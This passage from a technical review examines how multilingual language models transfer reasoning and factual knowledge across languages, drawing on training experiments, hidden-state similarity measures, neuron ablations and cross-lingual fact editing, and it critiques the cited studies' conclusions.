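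Even without further training, writing out its reasoning seems to help a model carry its ability across languages. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found that turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode narrowed the gap between English and other languages at every model size tested. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most of the remaining gap in weak languages comes from misreading the question, because reasoning in English can't replace reading the question.

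### Reasoning in the user's language

A Spanish speaker may want to check the steps as well as the answer, which requires a reasoning trace in Spanish. GRPO can't easily produce one if the model never reasons in Spanish, because it only reinforces what the model already does at least occasionally. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for reasoning in Japanese, and after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese. A version with continued pretraining in Japanese switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps. It remained competitive on English tests but fell behind on Japanese mathematics and science, and did worse than its predecessor on questions about Japanese morality and culture.

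Dobler and colleagues found a smaller drop in scores when they rewarded models for reasoning in the language of the question, using models that already did this at least occasionally. On languages from the training data, these models scored 1.3 to 4.1 points lower than models rewarded for reasoning in English. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or German.

In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) used far more data. They translated 2.5 million English examples, each with a reasoning trace, into German, Italian, Spanish and French. They trained a model with SFT on one language's examples to switch its reasoning from English to that language, then with GRPO on 20,000 problems to restore its accuracy. The table gives average scores over six tests in the target language.

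| Language | SmolLM3-3B: before | After SFT | After GRPO | OpenThinker3-7B: before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 |
| Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 |
| Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 |

Before training, both models reasoned only in English, and after GRPO they reasoned only in the target language. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to reason in another language and still perform as well as the English-reasoning model, which is true of the German and Italian averages. SFT had made both models worse in Spanish and French. GRPO recovered about a seventh of SmolLM3's loss in Spanish and a quarter in French, and about a third of OpenThinker3's loss in Spanish and three fifths in French. These figures don't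 support the paper's statement that GRPO recovered most of the loss.

The averages also obscure a loss in reasoning. On the three of six tests that cover mathematics and science, OpenThinker3 scored below its starting point in all four languages, by 3 points in Italian and 21 in Spanish. Better scores in reading comprehension and general knowledge offset these losses in German and Italian. The comparison also favors the target language, because the trained models had seen millions of extra examples that the originals hadn't. Without a version given the same training in English, it is unknown how much changing the language lowers scores.

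Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, need no translated solutions or correct answers. The model translates 1,000 English school problems into the other ten languages of MGSM and attempts each problem 32 times in each language. GRPO then rewards an answer according to how common it is across all the languages:

$$R(y) = \log\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} p_k(y)\right)$$

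Here $L$ is the number of languages and $p_k(y)$ is the share of attempts in language $k$ that gave the answer $y$. The correct answer to the candle problem from Kang and colleagues is 8 centimetres. Suppose there are only two languages, and 28 of 32 attempts in English give 8. In Swahili, 8 of 32 attempts give 8, while 16 give 480 because the model misreads the question. The answer 8 has an average share of 36/64 and scores −0.58, while 480 has an average share of 16/64 and scores −1.39. The model learns to prefer 8 in Swahili without being told the right answer. If the English attempts had mostly been wrong, it would have learned the wrong answer in the same way.

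Average MGSM accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 Instruct model, from 44.2% to 59.3% for the 7-billion version, and from 55.2% to 76.9% for the 14-billion version. When Elhady and colleagues trained the 7-billion model only on Bengali versions of the problems, accuracy rose by 23.8 points in Bengali and by an average of 15.6 points in the other languages.

The same models were also trained with English-only SFT, using the method from *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*. The largest model reached 75.6%, almost as high as with the consistency reward, so English SFT can transfer well. But the SFT model reasoned in English, quoting phrases from the question, and used about three times as many tokens as the model trained with the consistency reward, which reasoned in the user's language. Neither method reliably helped the weakest language. The 7-billion-parameter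 model's Swahili score fell from 19.8% to 17.6% with the consistency reward and to 8.8% with English SFT.

Training with English material can still help in such languages. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) has a Qwen3 model attempt a problem in one of 17 African languages, while a second copy is given the English question and a reference solution and guides the attempt token by token. This improved mathematics in all 17 languages and worked substantially better than GRPO-style RL. Both copies have the same weights, so part of the learner's difficulty must have been in using its existing reasoning ability in those languages. But the English solutions also supplied some outside help, so not all of the gain came from ability the model already had.

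## Whether similar internal activity shows where the ability lives

Test scores can show that English training improved a model's Thai, but not whether the model reasons in both languages with the same internal mechanism, because two separate mechanisms could produce the same answers. Hu and colleagues therefore examined the internal activity of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat while it processed the same questions in different languages. Based on the results, they refined their view, proposing that the model reasons with similar groups of neurons in every language but stores each language's facts in different neurons.

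### Hidden states and neurons

LLaMA-2-7B processes text in 32 layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents information about the token and the text before it. Each layer adds its output to these numbers and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the most recent token's hidden state.

Each layer starts with an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately, using 11,008 neurons. Each neuron calculates one number, its activation, from the hidden state and multiplies its own fixed list of 4,096 numbers by it. The layer adds these scaled lists to the hidden state, so a neuron whose activation is near zero changes almost nothing.

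Hu and colleagues took both of their measurements at the last token of the question, when the model has read everything and is about to answer. The first is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For a question $x$, they compute

$$\text{CS}(x) = \frac{1}{N\,|\mathcal{L}|\,(|\mathcal{L}|-1)} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{a \neq b} \frac{h_n^a(x) \cdot h_n^b(x)}{|h_n^a(x)|\,|h_n^b(x)|}$$

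where $N$ is the number of layers, $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of languages and $h_n^a(x)$ is the hidden state after layer $n$ when the question is in language $a$. The score is the average similarity over all layers and all pairs of languages.

The second measure, neuron activation overlap, counts the neurons that are active in every language:

$$\text{NAO} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_m|}{\left(|S_1| + |S_2| + \dots + |S_m|\right)/m}$$

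Here $m$ is the number of languages, and $S_1$ is the set of neurons whose absolute activation exceeds a chosen threshold when the question is in the first language. The other sets are defined the same way for the other languages. The denominator is the average size of these sets. Suppose a question activates ten neurons in English and six in Chinese, and four neurons are in both sets. The average size is (10 + 6) / 2 = 8, so the overlap is 4 / 8 = 0.5. If both versions activated the same neurons, the overlap would be 1.

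The measure becomes stricter as the number of languages grows. Suppose the Hebrew version activates eight neurons, including only two of the four that English and Chinese share. The average is still 8, so the overlap for all three languages is 2 / 8 = 0.25, even though English and Chinese overlap as much as before. One language that the model processes poorly can therefore pull down the score.

### More alike for reasoning than for facts

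To study factual recall, Hu and colleagues used questions from three existing datasets (MKQA, BoolQ and AmbigQA). Most of the questions need a single fact; one asks whether people in Iran and Afghanistan speak the same language. The researchers averaged each measure over 100 questions per dataset, before and after fine-tuning, and limited every fine-tuning run to about 150 weight updates so that differences in the amount of training wouldn't affect the comparison.

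Both measures were significantly higher for reasoning than for factual questions, even before fine-tuning. The difference in neuron overlap held at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Fine-tuning on reasoning tasks raised both measures on those tasks, while fine-tuning on factual questions produced no significant increase and sometimes a decrease.

The gap was widest in layers 6 to 25. Earlier research on language models had suggested that the middle layers process concepts and the last few turn the result into words of a particular language, so reasoning shared across languages should appear in the middle layers. In layers 26 to 32, the two kinds of question looked similar before training, and afterwards internal activity became more alike across languages only for the reasoning questions.

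Hu and colleagues attribute that last increase to the model's answers becoming more consistent across languages. If the model is about to write "D" whether the question is in Polish or Japanese, activity in its last few layers should be similar for both, even if it reached the answer differently in each language. Similarity in the upper layers is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is shared. The middle layers are more informative, but the comparison there also has a problem.

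### The same words at the end of every question

All KFRD questions open with the same instruction and list four options from A to D. For the internal measurements, Hu and colleagues also ended each question with "Which option should I choose?", translated into the language of the question. The factual questions share only the final question mark.

At the last token of a KFRD question, the model has just read a stock phrase and is about to write one of four letters, whatever the language. At the end of a factual question, it has just read text specific to that question and is usually about to write a word in the question's language, such as Polish or Japanese. This difference alone could make the reasoning questions look more alike across languages than the factual ones. Comparing questions that don't match, such as an addition problem in English and a sorting problem in Chinese, would test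 this. If they were nearly as similar as two versions of the same problem, the measure would mostly be detecting the template. Hu and colleagues' formula compares only versions of the same question.

*Lost in Multilinguality* makes this comparison for facts, using LLaMA-2-7B among other models. Every question has a fixed form, such as "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:". The average cosine similarity between hidden states in English and in eleven other languages rose to about 0.8 in the middle layers. Factual questions that share a template can evidently produce very similar hidden states. The 0.8 isn't directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' scores, because it is a peak and theirs are averages over all layers.

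The researchers then compared the Canadian question in one language with a question about Spain's capital in another, and with a question about Spain's official language. Up to about layer 9, these pairs were about as similar as translations, so the similarity did not depend on what the question asked. After that, pairs about different kinds of fact became less similar, and from layer 12 so did pairs about the same kind of fact in different countries. Only translations remained highly similar until about layer 28.

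Some of the similarity in the middle layers therefore reflects the particular fact. LLaMA-2 seems to represent Ottawa in much the same way whether it reads the question in English or Chinese, which is some evidence against a strict division of facts by language. But the similarity is measured after the model has begun to recall the fact, and the model could have recalled it from separate English and Chinese records.

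Even punctuation affects these scores. LLaMA-2 usually treats the final colon as a separate token, which made its early layers look very similar across languages. Japanese and Chinese were exceptions because they use a different colon character. BLOOM often merges the colon with the word before it, and its early layers looked less similar. Hu and colleagues tried to prevent this by ending every question with a question mark, although Arabic, Chinese and Japanese don't use the Latin question mark.

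The neurons that Hu and colleagues counted as "activated" probably include some that played no part in the answer. A neuron's activation in LLaMA-2 is the product of two numbers, and they looked at only one of them, the gate. A neuron with an open gate contributes almost nothing if the other number is near zero.

Hu and colleagues used overall statistics like these and did not single out particular neurons. More detailed statistics of the same kind wouldn't show where the ability lives either, because neurons can be active during a task without contributing to it. Researchers can only find out whether neurons contribute by changing their activity and seeing whether the answers change.

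### Taking the language out of a hidden state

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, tried this on ten models. They averaged the hidden states of many questions in each of eleven languages, which gave one typical hidden state per language at each layer. They then split these averages into a part common to all the languages and a small set of directions along which the languages differ. While the model worked on a problem, they subtracted the second part:

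$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda\, M_s M_s^{\top} h$$

$h$ is the hidden state, the columns of $M_s$ are the directions that distinguish the languages, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the components along those directions to remove. The main experiments removed these components in the middle layers and restored them in the higher layers, because models increasingly replied in English when the components were not restored.

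Average accuracy rose for all ten models on all three tests.

| Test | Average gain over ten models | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 1.7 points | 0.5 and 3.5 |
| XWinograd (common-sense inference) | 2.9 points | 1.0 and 5.9 |
| M-MMLU (knowledge-heavy exam questions) | 3.0 points | 0.5 and 4.0 |

The individual gains are small. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 56.4% on MGSM without any intervention in one experiment and 55.8% in another, so an increase of half a point could be chance, though that is unlikely to explain thirty increases out of thirty. Accuracy also fell when Zhao and colleagues did the opposite and strengthened the language-specific components, most steeply in the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

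The order of the gains is weak evidence against Hu and colleagues' hypothesis of separate storage. If a model kept its Bengali facts in a specifically Bengali part of its activity, removing the Bengali component should have lowered scores on the exam questions, but those scores rose the most. The evidence is weak because the components Zhao and colleagues removed are averages over many questions, which capture what all Bengali text has in common and would miss a record of one particular fact.

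English scores on MGSM also rose in seven of the ten models. Solving an English problem doesn't require transfer from another language, so some of the benefit must come from something else. The removed directions may have carried other information that interfered with solving the problems.

Zhao and colleagues also compared their intervention with training the 3B model on 7,500 mathematics problems translated into all the test languages. The intervention brought the model's MGSM average to 59.0%, compared with 60.3% for reinforcement learning and 49.1% for supervised fine-tuning. The 49.1% is doubtful because all eleven scores behind it are exact multiples of 10. This would happen if the researchers had tested that version on about ten problems per language, while the other scores fit the full 250.

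The experiment mostly shows where reasoning doesn't happen. Eleven languages can differ along at most eleven directions, and a hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 dimensions. Reasoning evidently doesn't depend on those few directions in the middle layers, but it could depend on any of the thousands that remain.

### Switching neurons off

Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked for the neurons that bring different languages together in the first place. They estimated the centre of the region that English and, say, Japanese share in the middle layers, and scored each neuron by how far its contribution moves a hidden state towards that centre:

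$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[\cos(h_k + \alpha_{i,k} v_i,\, C) - \cos(h_k,\, C)\Big]$$

For sentence $k$, $h_k$ is the hidden state just before the feed-forward step, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is that neuron's fixed vector. $C$ is the shared centre at that layer.

They then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the first 20 layers of Llama-3-8B, or 0.2% of all its neurons. Normally, a sentence and its translation have more similar hidden states than two unrelated sentences do. With these neurons off, this difference in similarity shrank sharply, and for Japanese and Korean it almost disappeared. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

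Tezuka and Inoue also tested the model on MKQA, one of the factual datasets that Hu and colleagues used. The table covers questions that the model could already answer reasonably well. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct one.

| Language | F1 before | Change, 1,000 transfer neurons off | Change, 1,000 random neurons off |
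|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

Tezuka and Inoue conclude that these neurons are essential for reasoning, but MKQA mostly tests recall, so the result is more interesting as evidence about factual recall. If the model answered Dutch questions from a separate Dutch store, it shouldn't matter much whether the question first reached a region shared with English, yet accuracy in Dutch fell by almost two thirds.

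The differences between languages fit the hypothesis less well. Dutch and Italian hidden states are already close to English ones, so they should depend least on neurons that move them towards English, and switching the neurons off did leave more of their similarity to English intact. Yet their scores fell most. Korean lost nearly all of its measured similarity but only a tenth of its score. In these four languages, a larger loss of similarity did not mean a larger drop in score, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring one from the other.

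The Dutch and Italian neurons may do something more general than moving between languages. The two lists share three quarters of their combined neurons, compared with 39% for Japanese and Dutch. Switching off the same neurons while asking the questions in English would help settle this, because a large drop in performance there couldn't come from a failure to reach the English region.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, tracked shared neurons across 20 open models released between 2023 and 2025. They counted a neuron as belonging to a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output for every sample sentence in that language. They called neurons shared if they met this test in all six languages, which ranged from English to Swahili. They called a language's remaining neurons exclusive, but the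 term is misleading because a neuron used by five of the six languages still counts as exclusive to each of those five. Both groups were tiny, at roughly 0.3% of the model's neurons.

Within each model family, later generations had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons and correspondingly higher multilingual test scores. In Llama 1 and Qwen1.5, removing shared neurons did about as much damage per neuron as removing exclusive ones. In Qwen2.5, removing shared neurons did far more damage, often by several orders of magnitude. Hu and colleagues' main model dates from 2023, near the older end of this range, so it may separate languages more sharply than current models do.

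Chen and colleagues measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, which means the models got worse at predicting ordinary text. Neurons that every language needs for predicting text could handle word order, punctuation or the basic running of the network. The experiment shows that newer models rely heavily on a few neurons common to all six languages, but it does not show whether those neurons do anything like the "abstract thought" of the title.

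A second experiment bears more directly on reasoning. Chen and colleagues continued pretraining three Llama models on ordinary documents in several languages, letting only the shared neurons, only the exclusive neurons or only a random set change. Training the set that worked best for each model raised its average MGSM score by 4.0 to 5.7 points, but its score on a translated version of MMLU by only 0.1 to 1.7. They infer that the training improved reasoning more than recall.

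But the exclusive neurons were the best choice for two of the three models. If the exclusive neurons help with the language and the shared ones do the reasoning, the improvement was mostly in reading Thai or Swahili word problems, as we would expect from Kang and colleagues' account. The measurements are also rough, since changing random neurons raised the 3B model's German score by 6.0 points, more than any of the average gains.

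Zhao and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with the knowledge-heavy test gaining more than mathematics. The two interventions differ in almost every respect, so their results needn't agree. But it would be risky to cite either alone as proof that reasoning is shared and knowledge is not.

### Changing a fact in one language

Hu and colleagues' claim about facts can be tested more directly. If a model has one record of where Alan Turing was born, changing that record through English should change its answer in Hebrew. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, ran this experiment on several models with seven billion weights, including LLaMA-2-7B. They built CLIKE, a set of about 35,000 general facts in 13 languages and seven scripts, which Diskind and colleagues later used.

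For each language, they took 500 facts that the model knew and changed the model's answer to each into a false but plausible one. Their main method, MEMIT, finds the feed-forward layers that contribute most to recalling a fact and alters their weights. They also tried a related method and plain fine-tuning, and the methods' results had a correlation of 0.87. They then asked the model about each fact in other words and other languages to see where the false answer appeared.

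When a fact in LLaMA-2 was successfully changed through English, the false answer appeared in 59% of reworded English questions, 54% of the French ones, and 56% of the Italian and Spanish ones. In Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian the figure was 4% or 5%, and in Hindi, Bengali, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic it was at most 1%. When the change was made through Russian, the false answer appeared almost as often in Ukrainian as in Russian (37% against 39%), but only 10% of the time in English.

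As in the regression on ECLeKTic, how well an edit transfers depends on script. An English edit works nearly as well in Italian as in English, but almost never works in Chinese. Separate storage for each language can't explain the Italian result, and a single record that every language uses can't easily explain the Chinese one.

However, MEMIT changes a route to a fact, and perhaps not the fact itself. It treats the feed-forward layers as a lookup table, in which the model's internal form of a name is the key and the associated fact is the value. "Alan Turing" is written the same way in English and Italian, so the edited entry is retrieved in both. In Chinese the name yields different tokens and possibly a different key, which would miss the edited entry even if both languages shared the original fact. So when an edit doesn't carry over to another language, the fact may be stored separately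 there, or it may be shared but reached through a different key. A failed answer is ambiguous in the same way. A failed edit is also consistent with the finding that separate tokens alone can keep facts separate.

Ifergan and colleagues show more convincingly that agreement between languages is poor evidence of a shared record. Of the facts that LLaMA-2 knew in Hebrew, it also knew 65% in Chinese, but edits made in Hebrew carried over to Chinese 0% of the time. This is an extreme case, because the model knew only 4% of the facts in Hebrew, presumably very famous ones, and even in Hebrew the edits carried over to only 19% of reworded questions. On average, the models knew 42% of the facts in at least one language and 28% in their best one. The first figure is about one and a half times the second, and the abstract's "increase of up to 150%" seems to be a misstatement of this ratio.

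Two of the models were pretrained further in a new language, LLaMA-2 in Chinese and Mistral in Hebrew. Edits made in English then carried over to the new language in only 4% and 6% of cases, respectively. Hu and colleagues found that another Hebrew version of Mistral carried over more than 95% of its simple reasoning from English. Learning to read Hebrew well seems to be enough for reasoning to carry over, but not to connect facts across the two languages. The two studies used different tasks, but together they support the contrast between reasoning and recall better than the similarity scores do.

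### Bringing languages closer on purpose

If similar hidden states caused transfer, making them more similar should improve it. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested this in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They used XLM-R, a model with 270 million weights that represents text but doesn't generate it. They trained it on translated sentences in four pairs of languages, such as German and English, to make the hidden states of matching words or sentences more similar. Then they trained it in English to label parts of speech and sort sentences into categories, and tested it on both tasks in nine other languages.

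When training on the English task could change the whole model, the earlier training made little difference. Accuracy at tagging parts of speech changed by −3 to +4 points from 72%, and accuracy at sorting sentences changed by −4 to +1 points from 88%. The results were more mixed when the English task trained only a final layer on top of the frozen model. Pulling sentences together raised the sorting score by 10 to 15 points from 72%, while pulling only words together lowered it by 6 to 20 points.

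Veitsman and colleagues conclude that similar internal activity across languages doesn't reliably predict transfer. They explain that training to make this activity more similar often pushed the weights in a direction almost at right angles to training on the task, so progress on one did little for the other.

Their evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Many of the languages were already close, with a similarity of about 0.98 between Spanish and English, and most of the increases were below 0.02. Training on words alone hurt most often, and it was the only setting in which the languages didn't generally move closer in the middle of the network. XLM-R is also very different from a model that solves word problems. Still, even the best frozen model reached only about 87%, no better than ordinary English fine-tuning without alignment. Gaber and colleagues found something similar in a model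 that generates text. Rewarding similar activity for matching English and Arabic passages barely improved recall across the two languages.

So the rise in similarity that Hu and colleagues saw after fine-tuning could be a by-product of learning to answer correctly in ten languages, rather than a cause of that ability.

### What it would take to locate the ability

To show that particular neurons are responsible for reasoning in every language, a researcher would need to choose them using one set of questions, switch them off, and test the model on new questions. Reasoning should get worse in English, Chinese and Hebrew, while factual recall and ordinary reading stay mostly intact. The neurons found so far don't meet the second condition. Those that Tezuka and Inoue identified severely affect answers to factual questions, and Chen and colleagues' shared neurons affect the prediction of any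 text. The reasoning and factual questions would also need the same template and the same kind of answer, as in the comparison using Gao and colleagues' invented places.

Copying activity from one language to another would reveal more than deleting it. Suppose the model reads "22 plus 23" in English and "30 plus 14" in Chinese, and a researcher copies the candidate neurons' activations from the English run into the Chinese run. If the model then answers 45 in Chinese, those neurons carry the sum in a form that both languages use. Similarly, if copying one layer's activity from an English question about Canada's capital makes the model answer "Ottawa" in Chinese to a question about Spain's, the two languages share the fact from that layer onwards. Repeating the copy at earlier layers would show where the sharing begins, and whether that is before or after the model looks up the fact.

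Neither test shows what English fine-tuning changed. To find out, a researcher could fine-tune a model in English, undo the changes in some layers and test it again in English and Thai. If the transfer comes from shared reasoning machinery in layers 6 to 25, undoing the changes there should remove the gains in both languages, and undoing them in the same number of other layers should remove much less. If the gains come mainly from learning how to answer, undoing the changes in the last layers should remove the most. With LoRA, the experiment would take little computation, because the researcher can switch off the added matrices one layer at a time without retraining.
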